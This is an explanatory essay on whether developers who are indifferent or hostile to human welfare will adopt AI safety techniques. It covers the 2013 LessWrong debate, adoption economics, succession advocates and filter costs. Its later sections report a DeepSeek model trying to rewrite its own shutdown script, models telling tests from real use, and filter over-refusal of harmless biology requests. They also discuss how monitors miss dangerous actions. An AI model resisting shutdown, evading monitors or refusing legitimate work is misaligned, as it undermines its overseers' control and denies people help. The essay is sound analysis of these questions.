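# Whether safety techniques for AI can spread to developers who do not care about human survival or humane values

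## The 2013 argument about safety plugins

An AI safety technique is a method for keeping an AI system from doing harm. For instance, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, or run a second program that checks the first one's output. Most research on these techniques is about how well they work, but a technique protects nobody until a developer uses it, and developers differ in how much they care about the people it would protect. In January 2013, Wei Dai argued that developers who do not care about human survival or humane values will not use the techniques meant to preserve them. Dai is a computer engineer known, according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency systems and for long-standing contributions to AI safety.

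Dai made the point on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. The discussion was about the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, posted on 10 January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala wrote that the institute planned to develop a perfect theory of safe AI, then build a general AI on that theory before anyone else built one without it. A general AI is a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Fox and Sotala thought somebody else would build one first.

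### The case for imperfect safety

The institute wanted to build a provably Friendly AI, meaning an AI designed from the start on a mathematical theory showing that it will pursue humane values. Humane values are what people value, or would value on reflection. People disagree about much of this, but Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point to a core that nearly everyone shares, such as the judgement that destroying humanity or forcibly reprogramming people's brains would be bad. The theory would have needed at least two parts: an account of decision-making that stays consistent when a system reasons about itself, and a formal description of human values, or at least a reliable procedure for finding out what they are.

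The alternative is heuristic AI, which is built from methods that work in practice, without a proof of how the system will behave. One example in 2013 was OpenCog, an open-source project that combined many interacting mechanisms and human-like drives in one large, messy program. The natural way to make such a system safer is with a safety plugin, a safety technique that a developer can add to an AI system not designed around it. Fox and Sotala had only rough ideas for such plugins. They mentioned mechanisms for avoiding undesirable dynamics inside a heuristic system, and toolkits for "boxing", which means confining an AI so that it has little contact with the outside world.

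Their main argument was that heuristic AI would probably arrive first, whether or not anyone had made it safe, because a team willing to use whatever works has a decisive lead over a team that must first finish a theory. People at the institute replied that safety depends on deep choices about a system's architecture, and that the same choices would make a general AI easier to build, so the theory would save its owners time. Fox and Sotala were unconvinced. They compared the hoped-for design to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which researchers had turned only into toy programs. Any working system would need shortcuts and compromises that departed from the mathematics, and the proof would not cover them. The proof might also be wrong. A commenter who worked as a cryptography research assistant recalled a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that turned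 out to be false when a student tried to implement it. On this view, even the makers of a Friendly AI would want some plugins.

Fox and Sotala allowed one exception, which depends on how quickly AI would gain power after reaching the human level. In a fast takeoff (the 2013 writers usually called it "hard"), an AI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less, too quickly for people to correct mistakes. In a slow or "soft" takeoff, AI systems still become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to keep intervening. These definitions are Sotala and Yampolskiy's; others had reserved "hard" for a takeoff lasting months. If a fast takeoff were certain to follow the first general AI almost at once, Fox and Sotala wrote, proof would be the only thing worth attempting, however slim its chance of success. They doubted that anyone could be so certain, and thought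 that an intuitive estimate of 99% really means something like 70%.

Then came the numbers. Suppose the pure-theory plan has a 10% chance of delivering complete safety. Fox preferred a plan with a 40% chance of delivering a measure that is itself only 40% safe. The post leaves the multiplication to the reader:

- provable design: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10, a 10% chance that things go well;
- safety plugin: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, a 16% chance.

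Nobody had measured these figures. They illustrate how a mediocre measure that researchers are fairly likely to produce can beat a perfect one that they probably can't produce. Fox and Sotala did not want the institute to drop its theory. They thought researchers could work on both theory and stopgaps at once, and that the institute should in any case share its insights with the people building heuristic systems.

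### Yudkowsky: the plugins would not work

In the comments under Fox and Sotala's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and the main developer of its approach, objected to the 40% figure. He had seen many ideas for heuristic safety that their inventors thought had a 40% chance of working, and he put the real chance for those ideas at zero.

Yudkowsky's reason concerns an AI that rewrites itself. If each rewrite has a small, independent probability *p* of distorting the system's goals, the probability that the original goals survive *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Yudkowsky had in mind something like a billion rewrites. With a failure rate of one in a hundred million, which would be superb in ordinary engineering, the goals survive that many rewrites about once in 22,000 tries. A designer who thinks there is a "60% chance of doom" is therefore wrong about a problem where doom is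 nearly certain, and someone content with a 40% chance of success will never look closely enough to find this out.

Yudkowsky overstated the point when he wrote that over a billion modifications *any* such probability adds up to roughly one. At one failure in a trillion, the goals survive 99.9% of the time. His argument requires that plugins cannot bring the failure rate anywhere near that level, but that a design made for the purpose might, because a computer chip is highly deterministic and a program can check a change to itself with something close to mathematical rigour. It also requires the failures to be independent. If a system's goals either hold up under rewriting in general or fail within the first few rewrites, the billion modifications amount to only a few independent trials. The arithmetic is therefore sound for a machine that edits itself an enormous number of times with nobody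 stopping it, but it has much less force for a system whose developers can examine each version before making the next.

Some commenters defended plugins by proposing to combine several, since an AI is less likely to escape two safeguards than either alone, provided they do not always fail together. Two monitors that each miss a fifth of dangerous actions will jointly miss 4% if their failures are independent, and 20% if they miss the same actions. An opponent replied that a mind much cleverer than ours would find the one way past every safeguard, which amounts to assuming the 20% case. Yudkowsky gave such safeguards a modest role, as tripwires that may reveal that the core design is failing while there is still time to abandon it. He thought it suicidal to patch the fault after a tripwire went off and carry on as if the AI were back on track.

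### Dai: the careless would not install them

Wei Dai's objection applies even if a plugin exists and works perfectly, because developers still have to choose to install it. This is a bigger problem for plugins than for the institute's own plan. A provably Friendly AI that finished first and went through a fast takeoff would have effective control of the world before the other developers were done, so it would not need their cooperation. The plugin plan assumes instead that many heuristic teams are building general AI and that each must decide for itself whether to add the protection. Sotala and Yampolskiy called a version of this a frequently forgotten point. They argued that making only some general AIs safe is not enough, and that a proposal must also explain how most of them, or perhaps nearly all, will be safe, or what will keep the unsafe ones from doing considerable harm.

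A developer who "does not care" may be indifferent or hostile. An indifferent developer gives no weight to harm to others but still responds to money, law and its own safety. A hostile developer wants the outcome that the technique prevents, or would pay to avoid the technique. Dai's conclusion follows almost by definition for the hostile developer. For the indifferent one it is a prediction that could be wrong, because an AI that kills everybody also kills its developer, and a plugin might be cheap, profitable or compulsory. A developer of either kind is a holdout only if it actually declines to use a safety technique that others have adopted.

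Dai's point can be added to Fox's calculation as a third factor, *a*, the probability that whoever builds the system that matters has installed the plugin. The plugin plan then succeeds with probability 0.16 × *a*, which is lower than the rival plan's 10% if *a* is below 62.5% (0.10 ÷ 0.16). The plan's chance of success is 8% if *a* is 50%, and 4% if *a* is 25%. This calculation is an illustration that neither Fox nor Dai made. Fox may well have meant his second 40%, the chance of "achieving" the measure, to include getting people to use it, in which case the third factor counts adoption twice.

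The 10% needs a discount of its own. A Friendly AI helps only if it arrives before somebody's unsafe one, and the whole of Fox and Sotala's post argues that it probably would not. If the 10% describes the chance of success *given* that the institute finishes first, the adoption that plugins need in order to match it falls quickly:

| Chance that the provable design finishes first | Chance that the provable plan succeeds | Adoption at which plugins do equally well |
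|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 31.25% |
| 20% | 2% | 12.5% |

So Dai's objection does not by itself show that the institute's plan is better. It lowers the value of plugins by an amount that depends on how many developers refuse them, and in 2013 nobody had any evidence about that. The multiplication also assumes that a single system will be decisive, and counts only the chance that this system has the plugin. If any one of fifty unprotected systems could do the damage, 62.5% adoption would be far too low.

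### Whether a slow takeoff helps

Sotala replied in the thread that Yudkowsky was attacking a position nobody held. The post had already granted that plugins are useless on a heuristic AI in the middle of a fast takeoff. They disagreed about whether such a takeoff must come soon after the first general AI. If it does not, heuristic systems might be powerful but still controllable for a time, and some people could keep them from killing everyone while others finished a trustworthy AI. The post also said that the heuristic systems might help with the safety research, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt had already urged.

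This is also relevant to Dai's objection. In Sotala's account, someone other than the careless developer does the restraining, so the developer does not have to consent, and the plugins have to work only until something better is ready.

Dai's side answers that a slow takeoff also helps careless developers. A longer race gives them more time to pull ahead of developers who carry safety burdens, and by then the careful ones may have lost the power they need to restrain a rival's system. Two years after the exchange, Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that a slow takeoff might be just as bad as a fast one, because it would allow many competing AIs and let those "least burdened" with goals such as respecting human values prevail. They added that a larger number of systems spread through the economy would be harder to contain, and that a takeoff could stay slow for ten years, give everyone a false sense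 of security, and then turn fast. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Wei Dai (2025) still lists the difficulty of winning an AI race under safety constraints among the problems he has spent years trying to get others to see.

The argument depends on two facts that the 2013 participants could only guess at: how much a safety technique slows down the developer who uses it, and whether anyone can impose one on a developer who does not want it.

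### The same terms today

Fox and Sotala have been right about the race itself. The leading AI models of 2026 are heuristic AI in the 2013 sense. They are large neural networks that developers train on data and then adjust by trial and feedback, and no one can prove how they will behave. Nobody has finished a provably Friendly design.

The safety measures on these models are plugins in the sense above, though much more developed than anything Fox and Sotala could cite. Developers use safety training to make models decline harmful requests, filter the models' inputs and outputs, monitor their behaviour in use, and test them before release. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes developers combining safeguards, much as the commenters of 2013 proposed, across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.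 The plugins also sometimes change what a company does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

None of this settles the dispute with Yudkowsky. Developers, not the models, decide when to train a new version, and they can test each version before release, so the billion unsupervised rewrites have not happened. But the checking is getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries,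 reports that frontier developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so humans may struggle to understand the system of oversight itself. AI development is still some distance from the machine Yudkowsky described, but it is closer than it was a few years ago.

Later evidence supports part of Dai's argument, that a working safety technique can go unused. Casper and Mindermann report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them and are held accountable when they do not. Their clearest case is sexual abuse imagery. The science of preventing it is comparatively mature, but protection is limited by low adoption, a lack of common standards, and the ease with which people remove safeguards. Removal is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose trained parameters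 anyone can download, run and alter, because one developer can install a plugin and another can take it out. This evidence does not show that the developers are indifferent to human life, since some may lack money or time, or may never have heard of the method.

Dai has since described another reason developers might not use a safety technique, which is that they do not notice the problem it would solve. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (Dai, 2025) separates problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from problems too obscure for them to notice. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand remains open, but quite likely to release one despite a problem they cannot see. Dai concludes that solving the well-understood problems may do little good, or even harm, because it removes leaders' reason to wait and brings powerful AI closer while the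 obscure problems remain. If he is right, a successful plugin can add to the danger even among developers who adopt it willingly.

The 2013 thread mixed three questions that are better considered separately: whether the technique works, whether developers will use it, and whether it is enough if only some of them do. Yudkowsky's objection concerns the first, which technical research will have to settle. Dai's objection concerns the other two and would stand even if every plugin worked as its makers promised. It can be tested by assuming that they do, then examining what makes developers adopt or refuse a plugin and how much damage those who refuse can still cause.

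## Which developers do not use safety techniques, and why

Wei Dai's prediction was about developers who do not care, but a developer can also fail to use a safety technique for other reasons, and the remedies differ. A company that would add a safeguard if it had the engineers needs help, but a company whose founder hopes that machines will replace humanity would refuse it.

### Reasons for leaving a technique unused

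A small formula keeps the reasons apart. Suppose that a developer adopts a technique when

*r* + *p* × (*s* + *w* × *h*) > *c*

The alignment tax, *c*, is the money, computing power, time or performance a developer gives up by using the technique. The private gain, *r*, is what the developer gets from using it, such as extra sales or an avoided fine. The probability *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance that adopting the technique would avert a disaster, which would otherwise do harm *s* to the developer and harm *h* to everyone else. The weight *w* is how much the developer cares about everyone else. No company does this calculation, and most of the quantities can't be measured well, but each kind of refusal comes from a different part of the formula.

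| Why the developer refuses | In the formula | Would it use the technique if it were free and cost no performance? | What would change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not believe in the danger | *p* is close to zero | Probably, if somebody asks | Evidence that the danger is real |
| It fears losing to rivals | *c* includes the lost ground | Yes | A lower cost, or assurance that rivals bear it too |
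| It lacks skill or money | *c* is more than it can pay | Yes, if setting it up is free as well | Funding, ready-made tools, or a supplier who installs the protection |
| It is indifferent to harm | *w* is zero | If it gains anything at all | Profit, penalties, or danger to itself |
| It thinks AI may or should replace humanity | *h* is small or negative | Depends on the technique | A better argument about successors, or else compulsion |
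| It intends harm | *w* is negative | No | Only other people's success in denying it models, chips or materials |

The third column sets *c* to zero. This test works best on developers who cite cost as their reason, since they should accept at once. It does not distinguish developers who don't believe their systems are dangerous from those who don't care, because neither group has a reason to object or much reason to act, and one customer's request could persuade either. To tell them apart, one could ask what a developer would do if someone convinced it that its system was going to hurt strangers. A developer who had not believed in the danger would act, but an indifferent one would act only if someone paid for it.

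Outright disbelief in catastrophic risk from AI seems to be a minority view among researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer to one question, on the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. But many researchers have not encountered the arguments in detail. Severin Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or only because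 worried people read more about them.

Company leaders' views on AI risk can be further from the median. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rates companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It says the leaders of the French developer Mistral consistently play down the risks from the most advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them.

Fear of rivals affects *p* as well as *c*. Even a developer that cares a lot will think its own restraint prevents very little if it expects somebody else to build the dangerous system anyway. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. These four companies have the highest overall grades in the ratings, so the pressure evidently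 affects even developers that care more than most about safety.

Indifference is the hardest reason to document, because developers do not announce it. It is also a weak explanation for ignoring extinction, because the developer would die too, which makes *s* very large. Someone who saw even a 1% chance that a safeguard would save their life would give up a lot to use it. A selfish developer who refuses must therefore also doubt the danger or doubt that refusing makes any difference. Indifference alone does more damage when the harm falls on strangers, as with fraud or sexual abuse imagery.

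Intent to harm is rarer, though examples exist. In 2023 the security company SlashNext reported on WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on criminal forums as free of the usual restrictions. It was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model. The seller may have cared only about money, but would still have refused a free safeguard, because customers were paying for a chatbot without one. In the same year an anonymous user set up an AI agent named ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It only ran some web searches and posted on social media. The project may have been a joke, but it shows that someone with this aim can use an existing model.

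The table makes companies look easier to classify than they are. An indifferent company has good reason to claim that its rivals leave it no choice, because that is the most respectable excuse on the list. Companies also employ people with different motives, and a company's behavior depends on which of them can stop a release.

### People who would accept replacement

Some people who know the technology well think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to take over from humanity. Many of them are making a moral claim, and they may care a great deal about the future but disagree with others about who should be in it. This distinguishes them from indifferent developers, with whom they are easy to confuse.

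The most eminent is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Sutton urged people to prepare for the handover from humanity to AI and not to fear it. He set out the argument in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or other body speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
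2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. He thinks we can choose to view these successors with horror or with the pride parents take in their children. He also said he wants such change to be voluntary.

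The argument is mostly a prediction. If its four steps are true, succession will happen, but whether it would be good is a separate judgement. The first step would be false if governments or companies agreed on limits, and the argument would then lose its starting point. The fourth step is doubtful as a general rule, since the most intelligent people do not usually run countries.

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines with godlike intelligence. He expected a war that would kill billions between Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would fight to prevent it. De Garis admitted to being torn but sided with the Cosmists. He thought that creating minds so far above ours was the greatest thing humanity could do, and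 that refusing to do it for the sake of one primate species would be a waste on a cosmic scale.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began online in 2022. One of its founders, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist who now runs a chip company and first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The movement professed "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" in an early statement of principles. Its founders argue that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, that life, markets and intelligence are all examples, and that people should speed this process up. Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that the process is good. Many who use the e/acc label mean only that they want faster growth and less regulation, so the label alone does not show that someone welcomes humans being replaced by AI.

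Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is often added to this list based on other people's accounts, not his own. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled a party at which Page argued with Elon Musk that digital life is a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and called Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans first. Musk, who became a business rival of Page, has told the story many times since.

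### Whether AI successors could matter as much as people

The best case for replacement rests on the idea that a mind's moral importance does not depend on what it is made of, rather than on physics or destiny. If a machine can be conscious, it can have experiences that matter, and AI systems that learned from human writing may well share many human concepts, including moral ones. People already accept that their grandchildren will inherit the world and hold values they would dislike. Excluding machine descendants merely for not being human would then look like prejudice. A supporter who also thinks that more good lives are better than fewer can add that machines might live in far greater numbers than people could.

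This argument overlooks a distinction that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). An AI might be able to suffer, so that mistreating it would be wrong, and still want things that are worthless. A universe run to satisfy its wishes could be empty of value. So even if an AI matters morally, it doesn't follow that it should inherit the future.

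Valuing humans and machines equally is also no reason to replace humans. If both matter, then so do the eight billion people alive now, which supports sharing the world with AI, not handing it over. Extinction is also irreversible, and nobody yet knows whether AI systems feel anything. A civilisation that waits can still choose succession later. Supporters of speed reply that waiting has victims too, since people will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. That is a fair objection to delay, but it appeals to the interests of living people, and replacing them would hardly serve those interests.

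A developer who wants AIs to be worthy successors has good reason to use techniques that make an AI kind and honest, and no reason to let a customer make a pathogen with it. They would reject techniques meant to keep AI under human control permanently. The sixth kind of developer in the table rejects safety as such, but a developer who holds Sutton's view might install nearly every safety plugin available today and refuse only a reliable off switch.

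There is little evidence on how common this view is among AI researchers. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wrote in 2023 that, as he recalled, more than 5% of the AI professionals he had discussed extinction risk with argued that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and about another 5% argued that it would be good. These figures come from his memory of conversations in which he did not ask a fixed question or sample people at random, and people with unusual opinions about extinction may be especially willing to discuss it.

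One premise of the argument that AI should replace us is that machines can be conscious. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola, David Chalmers and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median answers were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Most of the researchers therefore take machine consciousness seriously as a possibility, but that does not imply they think such machines should replace us, which the survey did not ask.

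Suppose Critch's total of about 10% were right for the whole field, and the people who hold the view were scattered at random. A research team of fifty would then almost certainly include at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ is 99.5%), but they would have less than a 1% chance of being a majority of a five-person leadership. Real leaders are not chosen at random, because founders pick colleagues who think as they do. Even so, the view can be common enough to turn up in any large laboratory but rarely determine what a company does. An employee who holds it could still, for instance, leak a model or quietly weaken a safeguard.

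### What developers publish

A company's motives are hidden, but some of its conduct is not. Publishing the result of a safety test that a company has already run costs almost nothing in computing power or delay, so it comes close to the free technique in the test above. (It does have one cost, which is that the result may be embarrassing.)

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The researchers could match a published result to 31 of the models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study. Nine models, or 1.1%, had a result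 available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

These figures are much better evidence about disclosure than about safety because, as China Economic Review notes, the companies could have tested privately. The count also gives minor models the same weight as flagships, and it goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT made such tests a public issue. Without the same count for American and European companies, it cannot show that Chinese developers are unusually secretive. It does show that, for nearly all these models, outsiders could not check safety from the developers' own results on the day of release.

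The Future of Life Institute looks at a broader range of conduct. For the July 2026 edition, it used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. In the table below, "Existential safety" is the grade for a company's plans and research for preventing AI from escaping human control or destroying humanity.

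| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
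| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not rated | F | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the four companies that did not answer the institute's questionnaire. The three companies that failed are among them, and those three come from the United States, China and Europe, so country does not explain the failures. Not answering might explain them in part, because ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and the graders had little besides public documents for a company that did not respond. Two of the ten record whether a company answered the questionnaire and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which are poor measures of how safe its models are. Yet Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, scored almost exactly the same as Z.ai, which did.

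Alibaba Cloud also does safety work without having published a plan for it. The Future of Life Institute found no safety framework from the company, which would be a document that sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The institute's reviewers still credited the company with two layers of protection, one from the team that builds its Qwen models and one from its security team.

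The opposite case is nominal adoption, in which a developer announces a technique, or uses a weakened form of it, without getting the protection. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most such measures were voluntary. A framework restrains a developer only if it specifies which results would stop a release and gives somebody the power to stop it. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model, and without one, the thresholds do not restrain releases. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. None of this proves that executives have released an unsafe model over their staff's objections, but the public has to trust them not to.

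Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by testing the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks. A company cannot lower or raise its score by staying quiet. But refusing harmful requests is only one part of safety, and the index cannot measure whether a company would hold back a dangerous model.

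### Signs of change in China

DeepSeek, which failed in July, published a summary of a risk policy on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes the rules. The company will test for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area it will place a new model in one of three tiers:

- L1: the model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may release it after the usual safety tests.
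- L2: the model equals or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the most advanced models that companies offer only through their own services. It needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- L3: the model matches or beats those most advanced models. DeepSeek will publish its weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

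DeepSeek approves online use and open-weight release separately, and it tests models meant for open release without the filters that protect its online service. This testing addresses a known weakness. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that about a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. So DeepSeek had working safeguards in the same year it received an F, but people who downloaded the model did not get them.

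The tiers are flawed because they compare each model with what other developers have already released. A model in L2 today drops to L1 once another developer publishes a stronger open-weight model, even though the first model is just as useful to an attacker as before. This is presumably because a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is free to download. That reasoning may be sensible for any single company, but if every company followed it, the least careful open-weight developer would set the standard for the rest.

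Other Chinese companies have moved closer to endorsing testing before release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which are all in the SemiAnalysis count. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, with thresholds fixed in advance and a way to shut the system down. The report does not bind the contributors' employers. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities have also begun to build a safety benchmark for AI models, though the concerns it names are data leaks and false answers rather than human extinction.

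It is hard to tell from DeepSeek's policy which reason had held the company back, because a company that had come to believe in the risks could have written it, and so could an indifferent one that expected regulators or customers to start asking about safety. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts that such voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interest. The first real evidence will come when DeepSeek's engineers want to publish an L3 model and the company's own test results weigh against it.

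## What a safety technique costs and earns its user

DeepSeek's committee will have to decide whether a safer release is worth its price, and every developer faces that kind of decision when somebody offers it a safety technique. Suppose for now that the developer has no rivals. It adopts the technique when

*B* + *d* × (*L* + *v* × *H*) > *C*

This is the earlier formula for adoption, rewritten so that capital letters stand for sums of money and small letters for plain numbers. *C* is the alignment tax, and *B* is the benefit to the product. The technique lowers the probability of an accident by *d*, and an accident would cost the developer *L* and everyone else *H*. The developer gives other people's losses a weight of *v*, which is zero if the developer is indifferent and negative if it is hostile.

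In a hypothetical example, a filter costs $2 million a year and brings in $0.5 million from customers who want it. It lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. Such an accident would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $10 billion.

| Developer | What the filter is worth to it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (*v* = 0) | $0.5m + 1% × $100m = $1.5m | Refuses |
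| Cares slightly (*v* = 0.01) | $0.5m + 1% × ($100m + $100m) = $2.5m | Uses it |
| Indifferent, but *L* is $200m | $0.5m + 1% × $200m = $2.5m | Uses it |
| Hostile (*v* = −0.02) | $0.5m + 1% × ($100m − $200m) = −$0.5m | Refuses, even if it is free |

The filter saves other people $100 million on average (1% of $10 billion), which is fifty times its cost. The indifferent developer still refuses it, because using it would lose the developer $500,000. A developer who valued a stranger's dollar at slightly more than half a cent would use the filter, and so would the indifferent developer if engineers cut its cost below $1.5 million. Even a developer with mild ill will toward others (*v* = −0.01) would accept a free filter for the sake of the extra sales.

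Wei Dai's prediction is much more likely to hold for expensive techniques. If the filter cost $50 million, the public would still gain twice that, but an indifferent developer would install it only if an accident would cost the developer more than $4.95 billion. A developer with only $100 million of its own at stake would have to value a stranger's dollar at about 49 cents to install the filter.

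### When the harm is too large to pay for

Courts and legislators can raise *L* by making developers pay for the harm they do, but a company can't lose more than it has. A company worth $1 billion loses about $1 billion whether its system does $10 billion of damage or $10 trillion. The threat of payment is weakest for an accident that kills everybody, because no one would be left to sue or collect.

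Developers who do not care about human survival in general may still value a safety technique because they want to stay alive themselves. Suppose ten people run a company, each values their own life at $1 billion, and a technique lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. The technique is worth $1 million to them (10 × $1 billion ÷ 10,000), so they would not pay $2 million for it, even though it would save an average of 800,000 of the eight billion people alive. If it lowered the chance by a full percentage point, it would be worth $100 million to them and they would pay the $2 million price. Self-preservation is therefore a much weaker motive when the danger is small, even if the risk to everyone else is terrible.

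### What developers have measured

The best-documented costs are those of Anthropic's filters. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses one program to read what the user sends and another to read what the model writes. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what they should allow and block. When the company tested the filters on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to a summary in *Exstill* (2026). Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the filters also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the company's model, Claude, refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. A company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would pay an extra $237 million for the filters.

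Anthropic, which invented the filters, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that such costs had made them less practical to deploy. The replacement described in the paper adds roughly 1% to computing on Claude Opus 4 traffic, which would cut the $237 million bill to $10 million. Over a month of traffic on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused one harmless request in 2,000. The researchers also found it harder to defeat than the old version. These improvements took about a year, and a developer who sensibly rejected the first version might no longer have a good reason to do without the filters.

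Averages over all traffic hide large differences between customers. The first filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam for AI models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder exam. A company that sells to drug laboratories could therefore lose its best customers, while one that sells to schools may hardly notice the filters. Anthropic found that larger filters made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can reduce the problem by paying for more computing.

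A high rate of wrongful refusals does not necessarily buy more safety, however. *BioFirewall* (2026) compared how three Claude models responded to biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The first two models refused toxins at similar rates, and chance could explain the difference, but Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences. This suggests that much of the burden on honest biologists comes from imprecise safeguards, which a developer can improve without giving up the protection. The refusals do not prove that a model recognised a toxin.

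OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. Developers reduce the computing needed by having a small program read everything and pass only suspicious cases to a stronger one. *Exstill* points out that each such saving involves a loss somewhere else, since the stronger program never sees what the small one missed. OpenAI also runs some of its checks in the background so that users don't have to wait, which means a user may already have the answer when a check flags it.

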